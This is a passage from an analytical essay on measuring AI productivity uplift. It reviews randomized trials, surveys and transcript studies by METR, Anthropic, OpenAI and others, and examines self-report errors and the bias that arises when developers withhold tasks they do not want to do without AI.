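A no-AI group is only useful if its members work without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, enforced this condition more strictly than METR had. They tested whether AI could help novices acquire laboratory skills with both beneficial and harmful uses. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet.

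Both groups worked in the same kind of laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked independently and had no human guidance beyond safety training and a lesson on using AI, which everyone attended before being assigned to a group. The internet-only group could use search engines, reference sites and videos. The researchers blocked AI models on the laptops they provided and on the network, and also blocked email and messaging. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 participants admitted to occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding them did not change any conclusions.

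Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of participants with AI (4 people) and 6.6% of those without it (5 people) completed the main sequence of tasks. The ratio between the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through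 the intermediate steps, and the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The trial showed no benefit in completion rate, but its measure of partial progress suggested some. Which measure matters more depends on what an organization needs. One that needs finished experiments would care most about completion, but partial progress is useful if a colleague can take over where a novice gets stuck.

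The trial gives better evidence of unaided capacity than of uplift. In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 novices succeeded (95% interval roughly 3% to 15%). The great majority of novices could not complete this work without AI in 156 hours of laboratory time. This group also worked without AI in the laboratory for the full eight weeks, so its results reflect sustained unaided work better than METR's, whose developers kept switching between conditions.

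AI made little or no measurable difference to the main outcome for either the social scientists in Brodeur and colleagues' study or the novices in the laboratory. But the social scientists were good at their task without AI, while nearly all the novices failed. A manager who knew only that the uplift was close to 1 in both cases might wrongly conclude that both groups could safely work without AI.

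Trained biologists would presumably do far better than these novices, so the 6.6% figure doesn't show how an established laboratory would cope without AI. It may be more relevant to staff who have used AI to move into a field they never learned, because they would have no earlier skills to rely on if they lost access. But even they would usually have colleagues to ask and written procedures to follow, which the participants did not.

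### Studies without a no-AI group

Some large or recent experiments on research work compare different amounts or kinds of AI help. In the largest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed researchers AI-generated feedback on their papers. They began with 34,340 preprints posted to the online archive arXiv in the first half of 2024 and randomly assigned each one to receive feedback or not. They randomized separately within 150 fields so that each field was evenly represented in both groups.

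Authors in the feedback group received a private link by email to comments on their paper, suggestions for alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing. The researchers excluded 3,320 papers that already had new versions by the time the emails went out in June and August 2024, because the feedback could not have prompted those revisions. That left 31,020 papers, 15,542 of them in the feedback group.

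In the month after the emails, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions, compared with 0.039 in the other group. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative increase of 12.55%. The absolute increase is about one revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 80 revisions across the whole feedback group.

The relative increase looks much larger than the absolute one because so few authors revise a paper in any given month. It is also imprecise and only just statistically significant, even with 31,020 papers. If revisions are rare, independent events, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0023, and the 95% interval for the relative increase runs from about 1% to 24%.

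The increase was significant among authors with less access to expert criticism, as measured by the researchers' proxies. It was 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries and 18.9% for early-career authors. Papers with fewer references and authors with less-cited work also showed significant increases. For the opposite groups, such as authors in English-speaking countries, the estimates were small and could easily be due to chance. This suggests that AI feedback helps most where human feedback is scarce. However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the effects differ, especially when the overall effect is so close to the threshold for significance.

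The number of revisions does not measure whether the papers improved. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found little difference between the groups in corrections of language and formatting. Substantive changes were somewhat more common after AI feedback, though the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Any email about a paper might also remind its author to revise it. The researchers considered sending the other group an email without feedback but feared that authors would dismiss it as spam.

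The researchers argue that authors engaged with the feedback, because those who received it used AI more in their later writing. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since an email showing what AI can do might encourage people to try it even if they ignore the comments on their own paper. Many recipients probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback may be larger than the average across all recipients.

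The group without feedback was not a no-AI group. Its members could still use any chatbot they liked, and many probably did. Among authors whose earlier abstracts showed little sign of AI, Wang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 15.0% of the text in later abstracts for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for those who had not. The exact percentages are doubtful because software that detects AI writing makes many mistakes. Because this group could use AI, its 0.039 revisions per paper measures how often people revised without this particular feedback, not how often, or how well, they would revise without any AI.

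In a METR pilot reported in November 2026, every participant had AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data, run faster.

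People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone was given the same task, participants could not choose or withhold tasks according to how well AI would handle them, as they could in METR's earlier design. However, the result depends on that one task. Shortening a script's running time suits an experiment because the improvement is easy to measure, whereas the quality of a research question or an interpretation is much harder to score.

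METR's summary says that participants used one model or the other and mentions no group without AI. The pilot as described can therefore compare the two models, but it cannot measure either one's uplift over unaided work. Suppose a participant without AI would need T hours to match the eight-hour result. The uplift would be T/4.4 for Fable 5 and T/8 for Opus 4.6, and the ratio of the first to the second is 1.8 whatever the value of T.

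| Hours without AI (hypothetical) | Uplift of Opus 4.6 | Uplift of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 9.1 |

The pilot's result fits the first and last cases equally well. In the first, Opus 4.6 slows people down, while in the last, a team without AI would need a full working week to do what takes about half a day with Fable 5.

The comparison would be useful to an organization that distrusted only its newest model and could safely return to an older one, because it shows how much slower staff would be after the switch. On this task, going back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 would increase active work from 4.4 hours to eight. If the organization had reason to distrust both models, perhaps because the same company had trained them in similar ways, it would still need T.

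How much a team would lose also depends on the kind of research it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

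These are a company's estimates of its own systems, not results from an experiment with and without AI. But they suggest that an average across research tasks would poorly predict the effects of withdrawing AI. If OpenAI withdrew its agents, its researchers would have to take back most of the monitoring, but they were already doing much of the work on code for running models. The success rates do not show how many hours the monitoring would take.

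## How accurately do people estimate how much AI helps them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked their researchers how much AI helps them, which is far cheaper than running an experiment. If the answers were accurate, managers could use them to plan for working without AI. Suppose a project takes four weeks with AI, and staff believe AI makes them three times as fast. Their manager would expect it to take twelve weeks without AI. If AI actually makes them only 1.5 times as fast, it would take six weeks, and the manager might keep using a system she distrusts because she overestimates how long the work would take without it.

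People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but it had made them 19% longer.

### Logged hours and imagined hours

According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers in METR's trial reported how long each task had taken after finishing it and, when they could use AI, also estimated how long it would have taken without AI. Their logged hours closely matched their screen recordings, so their error was in judging how much time AI had saved.

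To log her hours, a developer only has to note when she starts and stops. To estimate her time without AI, she has to imagine how she would have done the task, including her mistakes, and guess how long it all would have taken. She also never learns whether that guess was right, whereas she can check a forecast that a fix will take an hour by doing the fix.

Task times have also become harder to log. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that these times are unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once. If a developer spends three hours supervising agents on three tasks, she could log either three hours or one hour for each task. Her daily total is still easy to record, but an experimenter who randomizes tasks needs a time for each one.

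A question about time saved is also ambiguous when AI changes which tasks people do. In an example from METR, someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours of work, the calculated speedup for the week is 3.9 times, though nobody would have spent three weeks on that website without AI.

### METR's survey of technical workers

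To reduce this ambiguity, METR asked about value as well as speed in its survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
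- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

METR expected the median gain in speed (3 times) to exceed the gains in value (1.4 to 2 times). It did not expect the questions about months and fractions to give noticeably different results, because it had designed them to be nearly equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say that she would have produced half the value in one month without it. For the four-week project, a gain of 1.4 times implies about six weeks of work without AI, while a gain of 2 times implies eight.

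METR also used one of the value questions to ask about other dates. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR notes that 1.3 is close to what the developers in its 2025 trial had expected. But the trial measured an uplift of only 0.84, so the match shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs. The survey's respondents did a wider range of work, and some may well have gained from AI when the developers did not.

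METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more accurate, but nobody measured how much AI helped them.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who use AI heavily may have been more likely to respond. Heavier users reported larger gains, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the median.

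METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

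METR's researchers acknowledge that their own bias could have affected this review, and valuable work might not be visible from outside. Still, the review is a reason to distrust the largest answers. A few such answers can greatly raise an average but hardly affect a median.

### What staff at AI companies report

Anthropic includes small staff surveys in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the card for Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. In a LessWrong post, wunan quotes a description of one card that gives a median gain of 2x among heavy users and an average above 3x. One very high estimate can produce such a difference. If eight people report a gain of 2x and one reports 12x, the median is 2x and the average is 3.1x.

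In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) wrote in a July note that such results are useful but hard to interpret as a measure of acceleration. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who would agree could be between about 9% and 45%.

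In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticized the survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

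The gains Anthropic's staff report from AI have grown quickly. In March 2026, they reported a median gain of 4 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model gave an average of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR saw these polls during an 11-week investigation at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

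A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In an earlier note, METR cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research might depend on labour and computing power as follows:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

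If researchers became 12 times as productive with the same computing power, research would go about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's interval. However, AI was already giving them some help before October 2025. If it had doubled their productivity by then, the further gain would be sixfold and research would go about 2.7 times as fast, just inside the interval. The benchmark trend therefore casts doubt on the twelvefold figure but does not rule it out.

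Outsiders cannot do much better. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

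Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumed that the value of research depends on code and other work in this way:

value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, so an eightfold increase in code raises value by a factor of about 2.8.

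In the first quarter, staff reported a median overall gain of 4 times. Code output was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an overall gain of 2.4 times if their other output stayed the same. For the overall gain to reach 4 times, AI would also have had to raise their other output to about 2.8 times the old level. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview card says the acceleration was mostly in engineering and less in research judgement.

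Kwa's own method could also exaggerate the gain. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may write more code than is useful because doing so has become fun. After allowing for such problems, his central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate supports the staff's belief that AI helps them a lot, but not the size of the gain they report.

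For its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

Converting these answers into an implied uplift requires an assumption about how much colleagues contribute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40% of its members for agents makes sense when the agents make the remaining members at least 1.67 times as productive. If output grows only with the square root of team size, because people duplicate work and have to coordinate, an uplift of 1.29 times is enough.

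OpenAI's question asked respondents to imagine losing the agents, so it is closer to a question about withdrawal than one about speed. Their answers may include the disruption of changing how they work, which an uplift figure leaves out, but the trade was hypothetical. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). However, people can prefer a tool without being faster with it. For example, most developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor afterwards.

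METR also asked its survey respondents what they would pay to keep AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model guessed the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and employees have little reason to pay for gains that mostly go to their employer.

### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Researchers can estimate time savings from records of AI use instead of asking the users. For a prototype of this method, a researcher at METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researcher estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several agents were running. A language model then estimated, from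 a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI.

The ratio of time without AI to time with it ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The author calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

People use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If AI lets someone do 10 hours' worth of work in 2 hours, the speedup is a factor of 5. But if 4.7 of those 10 hours were for work with no value, the useful part would have taken 5.3 hours without AI, and the speedup falls to a factor of about 2.7.

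The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who codes with Claude for four hours at four times the normal speed and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

The language model probably overestimated the time without AI as well. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it had no information about whether someone threw the work away in a later session. It also based its estimates on a generic engineer, although staff tend to specialize in the work they do and would be faster.

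Counting only periods with a typed message may inflate the savings further. If a developer types a request and then spends 25 minutes reading the result, most of that reading time isn't counted.

The author calls the bound soft because someone could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code. This seemed unlikely for these seven people.

The author compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three of each other. But the human estimates were also guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. If people share a mistaken idea of how long unaided work takes, model estimates that match theirs will contain the same error.

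The author also asked several of the staff to estimate how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code on a few specific days. Their estimates were all lower than the transcript figures. But the transcript figures are probably too high, and METR's staff also gave unusually low answers in the larger survey, so the gap doesn't show that people underestimate how much AI helps them.

A trial like METR's in 2025, in which developers worked on one task at a time, could today miss gains from running agents in parallel. In the transcripts, the person with the largest savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, and with only seven people, the link between parallel agents and larger savings could have other causes.

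### Why might people overestimate AI's help?

METR's 2025 trial did not establish why developers thought AI had made them faster. Several explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them varies.

People may overestimate how much time AI saves because asking a model for code may be less tiring than writing it, and an easy two hours may seem shorter than a hard two hours. The evidence for this is weak, since developers in the trial disagreed about whether AI made the work easier. They also logged their hours accurately, so the easier work would have to distort their later estimates of the time saved without distorting their logs. An experimenter could test the idea by asking people to rate their effort on each task and checking whether they exaggerated the savings most on the tasks that felt easiest.

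Forgetting the time spent waiting for the AI could explain only a small part of the developers' error in 2025. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they underestimated the time with it by 39 minutes. Waiting took about 5 minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 10 more, so forgetting both would leave most of the error unexplained. Forgetting waiting time could matter more with newer agents, which can work for longer without a reply from the user.

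*People count work they would otherwise have skipped.* There is good evidence that this happens and can inflate reports of speed. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. That figure is also a self-report, but the review of eight pull requests and the gap between speed and value in METR's survey both support this explanation. However, counting such work cannot explain much of the error in the 2025 trial, because the developers defined their tasks before learning whether they could use AI.

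People's expectations affect their memory of how much AI helped. The developers' experience in the trial hardly changed their belief that AI saved them time. They had reason to doubt this from their own records, because the tasks on which they could use AI took about 135 minutes on average, and they had forecast 116 minutes without it. For AI to have saved 20%, the same tasks would have had to take about 169 minutes without it.

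The developers may never have compared the two numbers, or they may have decided that the tasks were harder than they had thought. The tasks done without AI took slightly less time than forecast, so unexpected difficulty is unlikely to explain the overrun. But a developer with about 15 tasks of varying length could easily have missed this.

Expectations are the most convincing of these explanations for the 2025 error, but the evidence is only suggestive. The developers' beliefs might have stayed the same because they had no feedback on how long each task would have taken without AI. Researchers could learn more by telling a random half of a survey's respondents about the 2025 trial before asking how much AI helps them. Lower answers from the informed half would show that expectations affect the reports, but they wouldn't show which half was more accurate.

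### The case for surveys

METR still recommends surveys, despite its findings about self-reports. They cost little, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. They can also include questions that a timed trial cannot answer, such as where AI helps most. In METR's survey, people who reported a large gain on one value question tended to report one on the others, and METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality. The answers were therefore not random, but consistent answers can still all be too optimistic.

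The finding that people overestimate AI's help is well known but rests on limited evidence. METR knows of only one study that compared estimates with measured results for the same people and the same outcome: its own 2025 trial, which had 16 developers and used older tools. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are newer, so better tools could explain part of the difference.

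The error measured in 2025 is therefore not a reliable correction for today's self-reports. The developers believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was about 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the median speed gain of 3 in METR's survey by 1.5 gives 2, but there is no reason to expect the same error from different people using different tools on different work. The true figure could be 3 or below 2.

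Anthropic's staff may be right that their newest model helps them twice as much as Mythos 5 did, but a larger poll would not show this, because the respondents could all share the same misconception. An experiment could test the claim by randomly assigning people to one model or the other, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Testing the staff's claim that AI makes them 12 times as productive would require some people to work without it.

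METR suggests that companies could improve their surveys by asking about value instead of speed, and by surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to see whether the gains they forecast match the ones they later report.

Its most ambitious suggestion is to ask people what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, and their employer could measure how long their work takes without AI during that month.

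## What happened when developers did not want to work without AI?

METR has found it hard to get people to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. In August 2025, it began a second study of software developers to see how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to risk being told to work without AI. METR concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI helped. The developers' choices also make the no-AI times unreliable.

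### Results from 57 developers

METR has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who worked on 143 code repositories and had a median of 10 years' experience. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. METR again randomized tasks, but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
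|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' result still looks like a reversal, because tasks in the first trial took 19% longer with AI. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that chance would produce so large a shift about one time in forty. But changes in the tools may not explain the whole shift, because the pay was also lower, the tasks were different, and 6 of the original 16 developers did not return.

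It is a little surprising that the estimated benefit of AI was smaller for the new developers, who worked on smaller projects. METR suspected that the size of the projects in the first trial had made AI less reliable, so one might expect it to help more on smaller ones. However, chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups.

METR began repeating its study in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, along with its reasons for distrusting them. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) wrongly claims that METR tried to repeat the study in February and could not, because developers refused to take part. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the opposite mistake, made in posts that present an 18% productivity boost as METR's finding. Those posts also get the arithmetic wrong, since people who need 18% less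 time per task finish 22% more tasks per hour.

METR thinks AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest a material acceleration but calls the method unreliable. In its longer account, it bases its belief on conversations with participants and describes the data as very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The conversations also call for some caution, because developers in the first trial were sincere but wrong about how much AI helped them.

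### People who stayed away and tasks they kept back

METR found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study because more of them said they would not want to do half their work without AI. METR does not report how many declined. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the finding but felt torn about returning, saying "I really like using AI!"

The developers who declined to take part probably expected more help from AI than the participants did. If they were right, the measured uplift is too low. It is harder to judge how their absence affected the no-AI times. Some may have declined because they had become slow at working unaided, and leaving them out would make the no-AI times shorter than those of developers in general. Others may be excellent programmers who work quickly by hand but even faster with agents, and their absence would have the opposite effect.

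Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The survey figure does not show how many tasks each developer held back. One participant said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

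This problem had already appeared to some extent in the first trial. One participant later wrote that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also tended not to submit large, open-ended projects because they were harder to define in advance. The trial's average of 101 minutes for a task without AI may therefore also be somewhat too low.

Random assignment cannot correct for any of this, because it makes the AI and no-AI tasks comparable only within the set that developers submit. If that set is unusual, METR's comparison is still fair for those tasks but may not hold for others.

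### Ten tasks, six of them submitted

A developer's list might contain ten tasks. Six take 2 hours with or without AI. The other four, like those the participant described, take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If she submits all ten, they would take 92 hours in total without AI and 20 with it. If she withholds those four, the remaining six would take 12 hours either way.

| Tasks in the study | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Uplift |
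|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9.2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Only the six she submits | 2 | 2 | 1 |

From the six submitted tasks, the experimenter would conclude that AI makes no difference, although it cuts the work on all ten by 78%. The average time without AI is just as misleading. A manager who relied on it would allow 20 hours to do all ten tasks without AI, but they would take 92. Withholding the four tasks makes AI look less useful than it is and the developer look more capable without it, so the manager would underestimate how much time withdrawing AI would add.

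The uplift of 4.6 compares total hours, so the long tasks dominate it. METR's logarithmic regression gives those tasks less weight and would yield an uplift of about 2.5 on all ten tasks. Neither method can determine the effect on the withheld tasks from the six that remain.

The example also assumes the developer is right that the long tasks would take 20 hours each without AI. She may be wrong, since she has not done them that way. If they would really take 5 hours each, the ten tasks would take 32 hours unaided, so the average would be 3.2 hours and the uplift 1.6. Estimates based on only the six submitted tasks would still be wrong, but by much less. How badly withholding tasks distorts the results therefore depends partly on how well developers judge their unaided speed.

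### Lower pay and unfinished tasks

METR thinks developers became more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because of the pay cut. Pay affects which tasks they submit. For example, take a developer who values her time at $100 an hour and would do all of her tasks anyway, with AI and without pay. If a task takes her 2 hours with or without AI, the study pays her $100 in either condition, so she submits it.

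For a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, she again gains $100 if the coin toss allows AI. If it doesn't, she earns $1,000 but spends 18 extra hours worth $1,800, and so loses $800. She would lose $350 on average by submitting the task, so she withholds it. At the old rate of $150 an hour, she would gain $300 with AI and $1,200 without it, so she would submit the same task.

A developer's skill and opinion of AI are the same at both pay rates. Because METR lowered the pay while the tools were improving, it cannot tell from its data how much of the selection each change caused. METR bases its view that expectations mattered more than pay on its interviews and surveys.

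Some developers submitted tasks but failed to finish them when they had to work without AI. One completed none of his no-AI tasks. Abandoning tasks can distort the averages as much as withholding them. If the developer with ten tasks submits them all, the coin toss might put three short and two long ones in each condition. She finishes all five AI tasks but abandons the two long no-AI tasks. Her completed no-AI tasks then average 2 hours, as they did when she withheld the long ones.

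Unfinished tasks are easier to deal with than withheld ones because METR has descriptions of them from before the coin toss. It can count the abandoned tasks in each condition and compare the totals. In the example, using the developer's estimate of 20 hours for each of the two abandoned tasks would bring the average back to 9.2 hours. This correction depends on her estimate being right, but an experimenter can try several values and see how much the result changes.

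The share of tasks that people abandon could even help an organization preparing to work without AI estimate what its staff might fail to deliver, but only if it knows why they gave up. A developer's failure to make progress on a problem after three days of work is evidence about her ability, unlike a decision not to start because she had more pleasant things to do.

### Hours spent with several agents

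Some developers in the study also struggled to log their hours when they did other work while an agent ran, and whether they count that time can turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the code, with the agent working for an hour in between. If she does other work during that hour, she could record either 30 minutes or 90. If the task takes an hour by hand, recording 30 minutes gives an uplift of 2, and recording 90 gives an uplift of 0.67.

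METR considered this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks, but it has probably grown since. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

This should affect the no-AI times less, because a developer working by hand usually does one thing at a time. But she might work on a no-AI task while an agent handles another, and stop every few minutes to check on the agent. Her recorded time for the no-AI task could then include interruptions that wouldn't happen if nobody had agents.

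Some developers also told METR that agents had led them to attempt different types of tasks, ones that suited AI. The study's no-AI times may therefore come partly from tasks that people would not have picked if they had expected to work by hand. This could make unaided work look too slow and counteract the bias from withheld tasks, which make it look too fast. Nobody has measured how much the two biases offset each other.

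### How large could the bias be?

METR replies to these concerns that the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It adds that the missing people probably include the most active users of AI, who may be of most interest, and that the problem will grow as AI improves. *Study finds most developers refuse to code without AI, raising quality concerns* (Bort, 2026) attributes to METR the much stronger claim that most developers won't work without AI, which METR's account does not support.

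A minority of tasks can still account for most of the work. In the ten-task example, the developer withholds four tasks, but they make up 80 of the 92 hours she would need without AI. The bias depends on how long the withheld tasks would take without AI and how much AI shortens them. METR collected neither figure for tasks that developers never submitted.

A range of assumptions gives some idea of what is at stake. If the submitted tasks take 6% less time with AI and the withheld ones take 80% less, the total reduction depends on how much of the unaided work developers withheld:

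- If they withheld 10% of the hours, AI shortens the whole workload by about 13%, an uplift of 1.15.
- If they withheld 60% of the hours, AI shortens it by about 50%, an uplift of 2.

The figure of 6% comes from *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis by a forum user called TFD. TFD used METR's published data to check whether the benefit of AI varied across tasks or developers. If it did, the tasks and developers missing from the study could plausibly have larger gains than those in it.

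TFD grouped the tasks by how much time developers had predicted, before the coin toss, that AI would save. AI shortened tasks by 12% when developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% otherwise. This supports METR's argument that developers withheld tasks on which AI would have helped more. But the difference is modest, and TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that it gave a larger contrast than the alternatives it tried. The post does not estimate how much of the difference is due to chance.

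The same result suggests that developers still overestimated how much time AI would save. A 12% reduction saves an hour only if a task takes more than eight hours without AI. Unless most of the tasks in that group were that long, AI saved less time than the developers had forecast. They may also have overestimated the savings on the tasks they withheld, which would make the bias smaller than their comments imply.

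TFD fitted a model that estimates the effect of AI separately for each developer, and the largest estimated reduction in time was 25%. Such models pull each person's estimate towards the average, because someone with only a few tasks can look exceptional by luck. AI may therefore have reduced some developers' time by more than 25%.

TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. For the missing tasks, it assumed an effect 7 percentage points larger, which was the difference between the two groups of tasks. For the missing developers, it used the effect estimated for the developer AI had helped most. Averaging these figures with the observed ones gave a reduction of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI and does not offer the result as a best guess.

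Even so, the true uplift could be well above 1.25. The adjustment assumes that the missing tasks resemble the submitted tasks on which AI helped most. If developers withheld every task that AI could cut from 20 hours to 2, the data would contain no such tasks, and no one could learn how common they are by reanalyzing it. The 20% is more useful for showing how much the answer changes under fairly mild assumptions than as an estimate of the true effect.

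TFD's adjustment also corrects only the estimated effect of AI. An organization planning for a withdrawal of AI would want a similar correction to the hours people need without it, which would require knowing how long the withheld tasks are. METR's dataset probably contains several hundred tasks done without AI, compared with 110 in the first trial. It is a better sample of the unaided work that developers were willing to do, but not of the work they were trying to avoid.

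### What does a refusal show?

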